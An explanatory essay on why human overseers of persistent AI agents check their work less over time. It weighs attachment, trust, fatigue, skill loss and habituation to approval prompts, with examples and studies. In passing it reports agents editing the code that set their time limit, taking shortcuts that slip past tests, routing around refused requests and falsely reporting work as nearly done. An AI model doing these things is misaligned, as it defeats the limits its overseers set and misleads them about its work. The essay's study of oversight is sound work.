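# How attachment to a persistent AI collaborator erodes its overseer's scrutiny over time

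## Persistent agents, their overseers and what scrutiny means

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal from a person, plans how to reach it and carries out the plan with tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment service. A persistent agent does this over weeks or months and carries memory from one session to the next. Some of the mistakes agents make are serious or irreversible, so many agents ask a person for permission before certain actions. The overseer is the person who approves, reviews, corrects or stops the agent. Overseers may check less over time, and one suspected reason is attachment to the agent.

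Suppose a woman runs a small booking-software business by herself. Six months ago she set up an agent, gave it a name and put it in charge of her product's code, her customer mail and her bills. The agent keeps a record of which customers pay late, how she likes her release notes, and the night in spring when the server went down. It can read and draft freely, but it needs her approval before it merges code, sends a letter or moves money. About 200 approval requests arrive each working day. She spends about half a minute on each, which adds up to an hour and forty minutes a day. Spending two minutes on each would take nearly seven hours. She has answered about 26,000 requests so far and approved almost all of them. In the first month she read the code itself, but now she mostly reads the one-line summary.

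She may have become careless. She may also have learned, correctly, that the agent seldom errs.

Ordinary products now come close to this arrangement. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", assistants that run around the clock on their own cloud computers and connect to more than 4,000 apps (OpenAI, *dots のご紹介*, 2026). In December the company opened them to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants with "ongoing responsibilities" that might, for example, start a refund request once the user approves. Plus users in the United States also gained a feature that completes purchases inside ChatGPT with their approval (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). Meta's Muse, another agent that can spend its user's money, soon became the top free iPhone app in the United States (Azhar, *Your agent, whose interests?*, 2026).

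### What makes an agent persistent

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, describes six kinds of persistence, and the operator's agent has all of them. It keeps the thread of a conversation (interaction persistence) and can pause a job and resume it later (task persistence). It stores what happened in earlier encounters (episodic memory) and the procedures it has worked out, such as how the operator issues refunds (skill persistence). The world it acts on stays changed between sessions (environmental persistence). It also keeps its credentials and permission to act after the conversation in which she granted them (authority persistence). The review treats lasting permissions as a different kind of risk from lasting memory, because policies and assumptions change while the permission stands. The operator therefore ought to check her own old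 decisions too.

*FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, distinguishes the two main forms of memory: facts that a system deliberately stores about its user and material that it recalls from past conversations. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all use at least one of the two unless the user opts out.

*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes a real counterpart to the booking-software case, in which one operator worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in one continuous line of sessions over eight months on a codebase of 633,446 lines. The conversation kept outgrowing what the model could hold at once, so the software compressed it into summaries. After each compression, the agent first read an index of its memory files. The last two months included 90 session boundaries. The human "sets direction, makes rulings, and owns all approvals". The agent usually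 does the first sorting of what enters its own long-term record, and the human reviews that sorting in batches.

A stable name and manner hide such seams from the user. Voorhees (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Dots* that he named his agent Puck and was using it more and more within days. Azhar has an "AI chief of staff" called R Mini Arnold. If a company replaces the model but keeps the name, the user still has a single agent to share a history with.

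Some of this steadiness is good for oversight. *Springdrift* (2026), which presents software for running long-lived agents, argues that an operator needs an agent to behave predictably from one session to the next, explain its refusals, and fail visibly. Predictable behavior makes departures easier to spot, but it also gives the operator less reason to look for them.

### Why the user is usually the overseer

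Agent makers mostly have the agent ask permission from whoever gave it the task. OpenAI's *introducing chatgpt agent*, the announcement of an earlier product, assured users "you're always in control", since the agent asks before taking consequential actions. The security guidance for OpenClaw, software for running one's own agents, assumed a single trusted operator for each installation. OpenClaw's newer wording also allows for a team whose members trust each other. These rules cover who may give the agent orders and don't require an independent reviewer.

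It makes sense for the user to oversee her own agent, because a second person costs money and she knows best what she wanted. But this gives her two conflicting jobs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a user who pursues her own goal with the system while judging whether each of its steps is accurate, appropriate and safe. They recommend that nobody who benefits from an output should approve it. A one-person business has nobody who meets that condition.

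Overseers also risk being held responsible for systems they have little power over. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped. They set out four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, observation of what it is doing, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is of little use to an operator who can't tell when to press it. Yet in the systems they observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control.

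### The steps of scrutiny

Scrutiny is the effort and skill an overseer puts into finding errors. A request from the operator's queue can illustrate its five steps. The request is to pay the hosting company's invoice of 1,840 euros to the account printed on it, which has a new number.

First she has to *notice the request*, which means recognizing that it needs its own decision even though it sits among forty that look like it. Next she has to *understand its effect*, which here is that money will leave today and may be hard to get back. This step is harder with code, because she can learn little from a one-line description about what a change will do once customers use it. Passi and Singh describe a "goal-plan-execution gap", meaning that an agent can go wrong both in turning a goal into a plan and in turning the plan into actions. She therefore can't rely on a summary of the plan to understand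 the effect.

The next step is *comparing the request with what she authorised*. She allowed hosting bills of up to 2,000 euros, paid to accounts she already knew. This payment is within the amount but goes to an account she didn't know. She never wrote down many of her limits, and some violations show up only across several requests, because actions that are each permitted can add up to something that isn't. An agent can also deliver a result while evading a limit. Passi and Singh recall that The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, responded to a time limit on its experiments by trying to edit the code that set the limit.

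*Seeking evidence* means checking the agent's account against another source, such as by reading last month's bank statement or calling the hosting company. Checking the output alone may not be enough. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to average the movement of a group of fruit flies. It used the movement of one fly instead, and the result happened to fall within the permitted tolerance. The researchers found the shortcut only when they retraced the agent's work.

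Last, the operator has to *refuse or correct*. Refusing this payment stops one transfer, but the same request may come back next month if the new account number stays in the agent's memory.

The operator catches an error only if she succeeds at every step. Even if she gets through each of the five steps nine times out of ten, given that she got through the one before, she catches only 0.9⁵ of the errors, or about 59%. The design of the queue can also make particular steps harder. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists approval prompts that come too often, are too technical, or arrive after the meaningful decision. The first kind gradually makes her less likely to notice errors, the second keeps her from understanding them, and the third leaves her little to refuse.

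### Detection rate and approval rate

The detection rate is the number of errors caught divided by the number present in the work reviewed. The approval rate is the share of requests that the overseer approves. Agents and their dashboards can easily count approvals, but a very high approval rate does not by itself show rubber-stamping (approving requests without examining them), because a good agent's requests deserve approval.

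Take 1,000 requests, five days' worth for the operator, and assume for simplicity that she never refuses a sound one. The figures are invented.

| | Errors present | Errors caught | Errors let through | Approval rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 50 | 40 | 10 | 96.0% | 80% |
| Sixth month, if the agent has improved | 10 | 8 | 2 | 99.2% | 80% |
| Sixth month, if her checking has weakened | 50 | 8 | 42 | 99.2% | 16% |

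Her approval rate rises from 96% to 99.2% in both versions of the sixth month, but she misses two errors a week in one version and 42 in the other. On the assumption above, the approval rate equals 1 − *e* × *d*, where *e* is the share of requests that contain an error and *d* is the detection rate, so the approval rate alone isn't enough to work out both *e* and *d*. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking how often an overseer disagrees with the agent and watching for a decline that suggests acquiescence. This measure has the same problem, because her disagreements fall from 40 to 8 in both versions.

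The detection rate has its own problems. Nobody knows how many errors ordinary work contains, so researchers use planted errors, which are known mistakes inserted into the work under review. An overseer who refuses every request scores 100%, so the detection rate should be reported alongside the share of sound requests she refuses. The detection rate also counts a clumsy sentence in a letter the same as a payment to a thief, unless researchers weight errors by the harm they would do.

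### Six things that can change in an overseer

Trust is the overseer's expectation that the agent will do the task correctly and within its limits. It changes with the agent's track record. Months of correct payments would raise the operator's trust even if the agent had no name or distinctive manner, and one invoice paid twice could quickly lower it without making her like the agent any less.

Attachment is an emotional bond with the agent, shown by distress at losing it and a wish to keep it. Shared history may strengthen this bond, as may anthropomorphism (the habit of attributing feelings, intentions or responsibility to a machine) and relationship-seeking behaviour (conduct by the system that invites a bond, such as claiming to have feelings). None of these requires the agent to perform well. Similarly, an update that made the agent's tone cold might end the attachment within a week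 without changing the agent's accuracy.

Complacency is checking an automated system less than its real error rate and the stakes warrant. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) reports no consensus on an exact definition but gives a working one, in which a person monitors automation less often than would be best and performance visibly suffers as a result. An operator can become complacent by giving the agent access to a larger bank account and continuing to check at the old rate. Complacency can also grow because other work competes for her attention. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises an influential account that describes complacency as people giving less attention to automated channels.

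Automation bias is accepting a system's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it similarly, as over-reliance that discounts contradictory information. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes a way to isolate it by counting the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then accepted a wrong output. A complacent operator never opens an invoice, while a biased one opens it, sees a strange account number and decides that the agent must have its reasons. Requiring her to write down the account she expects before she sees the agent's version might reduce the bias without changing her trust or her workload.

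*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) traces both complacency and automation bias to over-trust. That explanation seems too narrow, at least for complacency, because an operator who distrusts her agent can still skip checks to meet a deadline.

Approval fatigue is a decline in an overseer's attention to requests because there are many of them and they are similar. Sleep or a shorter queue should relieve it. It could affect a new overseer on the first day, before any trust or fondness for the agent formed.

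Loss of skill is a decline in the ability to find errors, and it sets in when the agent takes over work that the overseer used to do. Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Rest doesn't restore the skill, but regular practice without the agent might. Even an overseer who is wary, well rested and unsentimental about the agent can lose this skill and miss errors while checking the code carefully.

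### The causal claim and its rivals

The claim that attachment erodes scrutiny over time requires both that time with the agent increases the operator's attachment and that attachment reduces her scrutiny. If she grows fond of the agent but checks it as carefully as before, her fondness does not harm oversight. Any decline in her checking has another cause if she never becomes attached, even if attachment would have weakened it.

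The size of attachment's effect matters as well as its direction. In the table's bad version of the sixth month, her detection rate has dropped by 64 percentage points. In the simplest model, each month adds *a* units of attachment and each unit lowers the detection rate by *b* points, so attachment accounts for *a* × *b* points a month and other causes account for the rest. Attachment could be real and harmful but explain only three of the 64 points.

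Attachment could plausibly weaken scrutiny at more than one step. Asking the agent for evidence may come to feel like an accusation, and refusing a request like a rebuff, so an overseer who notices an odd account number lets it go. But attachment might also increase scrutiny, because someone who cares about an agent may read its work with more interest and want to correct its mistakes. Causation could also run from scrutiny to attachment, since an overseer who has stopped checking sees fewer errors and may like the agent more as a result.

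Other causes could produce the same decline over the same six months. The overseer may have come to trust the agent more as its track record grew. She may have tired of the review queue or lost some of her skill at reading code. The agent may also have changed how it presents its work. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, developers treat those approvals as success, and training then favours confident summaries that are easy to skim. Sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, could have a similar effect even if the overseer felt no attachment to the agent.

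The agent may also have improved, in which case less checking may be appropriate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people can't approve every action an agent takes on long tasks, and advises developers to use data on the agent's performance to decide when they can relax approval requirements. If an improving agent stops making obvious mistakes first, an overseer who tries as hard as before will catch a smaller share of its mistakes, because those that remain are subtle. Passi and Singh add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its failures are harder to notice.

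Fatigue, loss of skill and trust based on the agent's reliability all increase over time, as attachment does. If an overseer catches less in the sixth month than in the first, that alone doesn't favour attachment over the other explanations. Telling them apart requires comparisons that change one factor and hold the others constant. For example, a study could give a rested overseer with the same skills an unfamiliar agent that is equally reliable.

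## How a good track record leads an overseer to check less

An overseer who checks a reliable agent less may simply be using her time well. Each review takes time, and the longer an agent works without mistakes, the less likely the next review is to find one. At some point, reviewing the agent's work takes more time than it saves.

### When a review stops paying for itself

Suppose the operator of the booking-software business knows nothing about her new agent and regards every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). She then watches the agent complete *n* actions without an error. An agent with error rate *p* would do that with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so high rates soon become implausible. If she averages the possible rates, weighting each by that probability, she puts the chance of an error on the next action at 1/(*n* + 2). That is one in two before the agent has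 acted, one in ten after eight error-free actions and one in a hundred after 98.

A review is worth its cost as long as

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is now the expected error rate, *d* the detection rate, *L* the loss if an error gets through and *c* the cost of the review. The left side is the loss that one review prevents on average.

Suppose a careful two-minute review costs her $2 of working time and catches 80% of errors, and a typical error, such as a refund to the wrong customer, costs $200. The review then prevents $160 × *p* of loss, which exceeds $2 only while *p* is above 1 in 80. *p* falls to that level after about 80 clean actions, which the agent completes on the first morning. If an error would cost $50,000, reviewing is worthwhile until *p* falls to 1 in 20,000, which takes about 20,000 clean actions, or 100 working days at 200 requests a day. So she could sensibly stop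 reviewing small refunds within hours but keep reviewing changes to the customer database for months. Experienced users of coding agents who turn on automatic approval may be making a similar calculation.

The formula accounts for the errors a review can catch but leaves out what the operator learns about the agent, which she can use in later decisions. This gives her a reason to keep checking a few requests at random even past the break-even point.

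AI systems that check each other's work show the same pattern. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures trust by how many fewer resource-consuming checks an AI agent runs on a teammate with a good record than a copy of the same model without memory does. The more capable models cut their checks on a proven teammate by roughly 60 to 85%, while smaller models adjusted little or not at all. Agents that kept verifying everything used more resources, hesitated longer, and were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust. The results suggest that remembering a good record can be enough to sharply reduce checking, even without the tiredness or fondness that might affect a human overseer, though the numbers themselves don't carry over to people.

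### Rare losses and bigger jobs

The operator's queue mixes small risks with large ones. If one request in a thousand could lose her $50,000 and the rest could lose her $200, the average possible loss is about $250. If she puts that average into the formula, reviewing stops being worth the cost after about 100 clean actions. There is a 90% chance that those 100 actions include none of the $50,000 requests, in which case she would stop checking without any evidence of how the AI handles them.

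She does much better by treating the dangerous requests as a separate group. One arrives every five working days, so she sees about 26 in six months. Even if the agent handles all 26 correctly, the estimated chance of an error on the next one is 1 in 28, and a $2 review prevents an average loss of more than $1,400. She therefore still has no reason to skip any of these reviews. The agent's 26,000 other actions don't change this, unless she has reason to think skill at small jobs carries over to large ones.

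The calculation also assumes that the next action resembles the earlier ones. Say the agent has sent 5,000 renewal reminders without a mistake, and she now asks it to move the customer database to another host. The agent's *n* for database moves is zero. Some of its competence probably carries over, but she can't use the formula to estimate how much, and it is easy to treat the agent as one worker with one record. Often the job grows gradually, as when a refund limit of $50 becomes $200 and then $2,000, and each increase seems like a modest reward for good work at the previous level. The agent can also change, if its maker puts a new model behind the same name.

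### A record that counts only the errors she noticed

So far we have assumed that the operator knows which actions were clean, but in practice she knows only which ones looked clean to her. Suppose an agent errs in 2% of its actions. If the share of errors she catches falls from 30% to 10%, the error rate she sees falls from 0.6% to 0.2%. The agent then seems three times as reliable, even though it makes as many errors as before.

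The table keeps the agent's true error rate at 2% and the loss per error at $200. These figures are invented too.

| Detection rate | Error rate the operator sees | Chance that 78 actions in a row look clean | Loss that one review prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6% | 28% | $3.20 |
| 30% | 0.6% | 63% | $1.20 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 86% | $0.40 |

A reviewer reaches the break-even point for a $200 error after 78 clean actions. With this agent, a careful reviewer has a 28% chance of getting there by luck, even though her reviews are still worth more than they cost, and a careless reviewer has an 86% chance. The careless reviewer's half-minute glances cost $0.50 each at the same hourly rate and prevent $0.40 of loss, so she would be right to think that they waste her time. But the remedy may be to review properly, since a $2 review that catches 80% of the errors still prevents more loss than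 it costs.

The record therefore tends to confirm itself, because an operator who checks less notices fewer errors, which makes the record look better and seems to justify checking even less. Only outside information, such as a customer's complaint or a letter from the bank, can interrupt this cycle. Some errors never produce any, since a customer who gets a wrong and curt answer may cancel without giving a reason. Others surface weeks later, when the operator may not connect them with a request she approved.

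### Pilots in a simulator and drivers on the highway

Psychologists studied this problem in aviation decades before AI agents existed. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people run a flight simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions. The participants handled tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and the researchers measured how often people noticed the routine's failures. The routine's reliability either stayed constant, at a high or a low level, or switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people caught substantially fewer failures when the reliability was constant.

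It is partly sensible to watch a steady routine less closely, because one whose reliability keeps changing needs more attention. Competing work also mattered: when participants had nothing to do but monitor the system, they caught failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference. The operator of a one-person business always has other work to do. In the experiments, the effect appeared within twenty minutes, which is too short for much of a bond to form or for a skill to fade.

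Longer studies have been done on drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) observed people as they got used to partial automation. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, followed ten volunteers who drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and the distance to the car ahead, and Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car centred in its lane. The driver must keep watching the road with either system. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they handled a phone or other electronics or took both hands off the wheel.

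At first, automation made little or no difference to how often the drivers disengaged. By the end of the month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These are the corrected figures from IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which replaced lower ones after the institute found errors in how its analysts had coded the Volvo footage. Disengagement with cruise control alone stayed at or below the level of ordinary driving, so the problem lay with Pilot Assist, which took over more of the driving.

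Ten drivers is a small sample, and the follow-up matched the original result only in part. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with three further groups of ten, ten and nine people. In the second half of the month, drivers had higher odds of being distracted or driving hands-free with Pilot Assist than without automation. Two groups got worse over the month, as the original ten had. The last group was distracted from the beginning and stayed distracted more than 30% of the time it used Pilot Assist, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

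That last group differed from the earlier ones in several ways. *Rinse and repeat*, an earlier report on the same trial by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), explains that Volvo had updated the software twice by then, first to keep the automated steering engaged more continuously and later to make the hands-on-wheel warnings more urgent. The researchers had also started recruiting by highway mileage and had changed the training. Earlier drivers heard mainly about the system's limits, while the last group heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. Any of these changes could have made people relax sooner, and the trial can't separate their effects. The ratio for hands-free driving is large, but all three groups drove with both hands off the wheel for less than 1% of the highway time that the researchers coded.

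In a related study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Its Autopilot system issued a reminder when it detected no hands on the wheel, which drivers could dismiss by nudging the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations to more serious warnings fell by 64%. IIHS reports that the drivers also looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each alert. They had learned to answer the alert promptly without paying more attention to the road, and an overseer can likewise learn to click an approve button promptly without paying more attention to the work being approved.

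None of these driving studies measured how many hazards people missed. They also didn't vary the car's reliability, so we can't tell how much of the change came from its good record and how much from boredom or from drivers no longer feeling watched. But they do show that people supervising an ordinary machine became less attentive over weeks. The researchers didn't ask whether drivers had grown fond of the car, though much attachment seems unlikely after a month with a borrowed Volvo.

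### Does overseeing wear down the ability to oversee?

In all these cases, the overseer could still check well if she chose to. Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge an agent's work, a person needs to know the field, keep up with what the agent is doing, and habitually ask for evidence. According to Bainbridge's irony of automation, all three fade as the agent takes over the work, and the failures that remain are rare and unfamiliar.

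Mitchell and colleagues' evidence on experienced software developers is the closest to the case of an agent's overseer. These developers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also become less familiar with the code they have to review, until even simple problems are hard to find and fix. Beginners may never acquire the skills that checking requires. Expertise doesn't fully protect people, especially when they work just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Mitchell and colleagues also cite initial evidence, from recordings of the brain's electrical activity, that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity.

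Much of this evidence does not show a loss of skill. A developer whose skills are intact may still choose to trust the tests, and one who has lost track of the code may be able to catch up by reading it. Brain connectivity during essay writing is very different from the share of errors an overseer catches. A direct test would measure how well people find errors without help, before and after months of working with an agent, and compare them with similar people who worked without one. Such evidence is scarce. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most research on AI-assisted decisions covers a single session. The longer studies it discusses mostly examine whether people rely on the AI appropriately, rather than what happens to their independent judgement.

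In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university of applied sciences in three waves over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Daily use of AI rose from 52% in the first wave to 96% in the third, and participants came to rate AI as somewhat more reliable. The researchers also asked participants whether they felt able to check that solutions, including those produced by AI, were correct.

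| Share who felt able to check | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple problems | 100% | 94.3% | 86.4% |
| Difficult problems | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Complex problems | 65.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% |

The drop in confidence on difficult problems rests on very few people. Only about 22 answered that question in the third wave, and four more confident answers would have erased the decline since the first. The participants also changed between waves. Students made up 43% of the first wave and 61% of the third, which might by itself lower the share who feel able to check a hard problem. The study had no comparison group and no tests of statistical significance. Above all, it measured people's confidence but not their ability to check. Their confidence might have fallen because they were losing that ability, or because they had discovered how hard AI output is to verify,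 which would make them better judges of their own ability.

That second reading fits an objection Mitchell and colleagues take up, that the effects are modest and will fade as people adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. They give three replies. First, a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions, so she has to follow a multi-step plan while it is under way. Second, people already report that their attention and thinking suffer. Third, agents are changing too fast for people to catch up, and some improvements in reasoning make certain failures worse, such as inventing tools or misreporting what a tool returned.

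The first reply is persuasive about how hard the job is, but people can learn hard jobs. The second doesn't answer the objection, because someone who expects adaptation would also predict problems in a technology's first years. The third is the strongest, because the operator might spend months learning where her agent tends to go wrong, and then the next version might go wrong somewhere else.

There are also signs that decline isn't inevitable. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* describes research by Riedl and Bogert on chess players who received feedback from AI over time. Whether the players improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to engage with it. In the third wave of the survey by Hümmer and colleagues, the most common way of tackling hard problems was to think first, then search the internet, and only then ask ChatGPT. Habits like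 these might preserve skill, at least for people with the time and motive to keep them up. An operator with 200 requests a day has little time for them, and a good track record weakens the motive.

### When confidence comes early and survives mistakes

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, dispute the model assumed so far, in which an overseer's trust grows gradually as the agent does well and drops when it fails. They trace this model to 1980s research on much simpler machines. Between April and July 2025, they interviewed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, mostly in their homes and offices, and had them record their experiences in video diaries. Many described how their enthusiasm and use surged early on because they felt AI had made them more capable, and later failures did little to reduce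 either.

A business owner the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she credited AI with helping her leave a religious cult, and one failed task mattered little by comparison. A medical student said of an invented figure in some investment advice, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." A salesman said he accepted a small chance of error when a mistake would do him little harm, which is close to a plain-language version of the review formula.

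This correction is useful but limited. The researchers chose people who had already built AI into their lives, so they would have missed anyone put off by early failures. The participants mainly used chatbots, which at that time seldom acted on their own. Google funded the study and employs several of the researchers. The study also tracked whether people kept using AI, not whether they kept checking it, and someone can use a chatbot every day while still looking up every figure it gives her.

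Other evidence points the same way, however. The last group of Volvo drivers was distracted from the start, without weeks of good experience to relax them. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time even though they recognised its imperfections. Their trust seemed to depend on the system's transparency and consistency and on their own values, as well as its performance. The AI agents in *Trust Between AI Agents* behaved more like the traditional model. Their trust returned only gradually after a failure, and several failures close together did more lasting damage than the same number spread out.

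If an overseer can become confident in her agent within the first few days, her first month is a poor baseline for her later checking, because her scrutiny may already have dropped. She may also forgive the agent's mistakes because it is useful, not because she is attached to it. Rhonda stayed with her chatbot because of what she believed it had done for her, and an operator might forgive a double payment because the agent saves her four hours a day. Swapping in an unfamiliar but equally reliable agent would help distinguish attachment from usefulness here too, since an operator who values only the usefulness has little reason to mind the change.

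## Why frequent approval requests stop being read

An overseer can stop reading requests before the agent has a track record. The operator of the booking-software business faces a long, repetitive queue of requests from the first morning.

### From prompt to click

When the agent needs approval, it stops and shows the operator a command to allow or refuse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one such prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a single file. The prompt displayed a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, printed an error message if it didn't, made the replacement and searched the file for the result. The user had to work out from the code that all this would change one word. Only two dots in the file's path showed that it lay outside the current folder.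 One of the options was to approve the command and not be asked again about that editing tool.

Short commands can be even harder to judge. As Zhong and colleagues point out, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. A build command may bring in a compromised component that reads the user's private login keys, and the prompt shows only the command. An overseer can read every word of a prompt and still not understand what the command will do, which gives her less reason to read the next prompt.

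Approving a request takes one click, and the agent gets back to work. If the overseer refuses, the job stays unfinished, and she may have to explain what she wanted, wait for another attempt and read a new request. Refusing may not settle the matter either. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners. One had refused several requests while debugging with Codex. After a while the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still working within the limits the refusals were meant to set.

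The operator's 200 requests a day take about 17 minutes at five seconds each, or 3 hours and 20 minutes at one minute each. Five seconds is enough to read about 20 words, while a minute might be enough to open the file or look up an account number. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week in it, or four hours a day over a five-day week. On that schedule, spending a minute on each of 200 daily requests would take up five-sixths of the time.

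The requests also interrupt her other work. If 200 requests are spread evenly over eight hours, one arrives every two minutes and 24 seconds. Another practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that reviewing defeats the purpose of a faster tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

### Habituation to a repeated prompt

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and fell further with each repetition. A review, *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, describes an experiment in which the time people attended to a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to two within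 three exposures.

People who see the same warning repeatedly come to act on it less often, as well as look at it less. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week field experiment in which people heeded permission warnings substantially less often as the weeks went by. The decline was much slower in a second group, whose warnings kept changing their appearance. General tiredness can't easily explain the difference, since both groups went through the same three weeks. It probably arose because the standard warnings always looked the same.

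These security warnings tend to repeat the same message, whereas each approval prompt contains a new command inside a familiar frame. This might help overseers who read the command to habituate more slowly, but those who have learned to recognise the frame and click may not notice that the command has changed.

### Why people miss rare dangers

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 visual search study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when a target appeared in half of the searches and 30% when one appeared in 1% of them, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

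Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists who read mammograms missed 30% of the cancers at the low rate found in clinical practice but only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common. Because the cancers were the same, their difficulty can't explain the gap. People miss even more when targets are very rare. In a baggage-screening game that the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

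Researchers have proposed several reasons why people miss rare targets. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) suggests that people demand stronger evidence before they call something a target and that they stop searching too soon. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time.

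Demanding stronger evidence is partly rational. Let *p* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *R* the cost of refusing a sound request and *L* the loss from approving a dangerous one. To keep her expected losses as low as possible, an overseer should refuse whenever what she sees is at least

(1 − *p*)/*p* × *R*/*L*

times as likely to come from a dangerous request as from a sound one. If the two mistakes cost the same, this threshold is 1 when half of the requests are dangerous and 99 when 1% are. But the two mistakes seldom cost the same. Suppose one request in a thousand would lose the operator $50,000, and a needless refusal costs her $2 of working time. The threshold is then 999 × 2/50,000, or about 0.04. She should refuse, or at least look further, even if what she sees is 20 times as likely to come from a sound request. If she reacts only to rarity, she will wait for far stronger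 evidence than that.

The effect also makes a falling detection rate harder to interpret. At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues found, people doing 1,000 searches would miss 35 of 500 targets when targets were common and three of ten when they were rare. Similarly, if an agent starts making fewer errors, its overseer could catch a smaller share of them even though fewer get past her in total.

These experiments mostly involve finding an object in an image, whereas an overseer has to infer what a command will do, so the percentages probably don't carry over to approval queues. The direction of the effect may well carry over, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists radiologists, airport screeners and drivers among the people affected and calls it stubborn.

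### What users of coding agents approve

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and it warned of approval fatigue. The figure had reached 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These approval rates don't measure how many errors users let through.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users who click through commands are evidently still able and willing to say no to the agent. They may reject more plans because a plan gives them more to disagree with. But a plan also arrives before the work starts and describes all of it, while a permission prompt concerns a single command and may be the fiftieth of the day.

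Anthropic also had a research vendor measure detection directly. The vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

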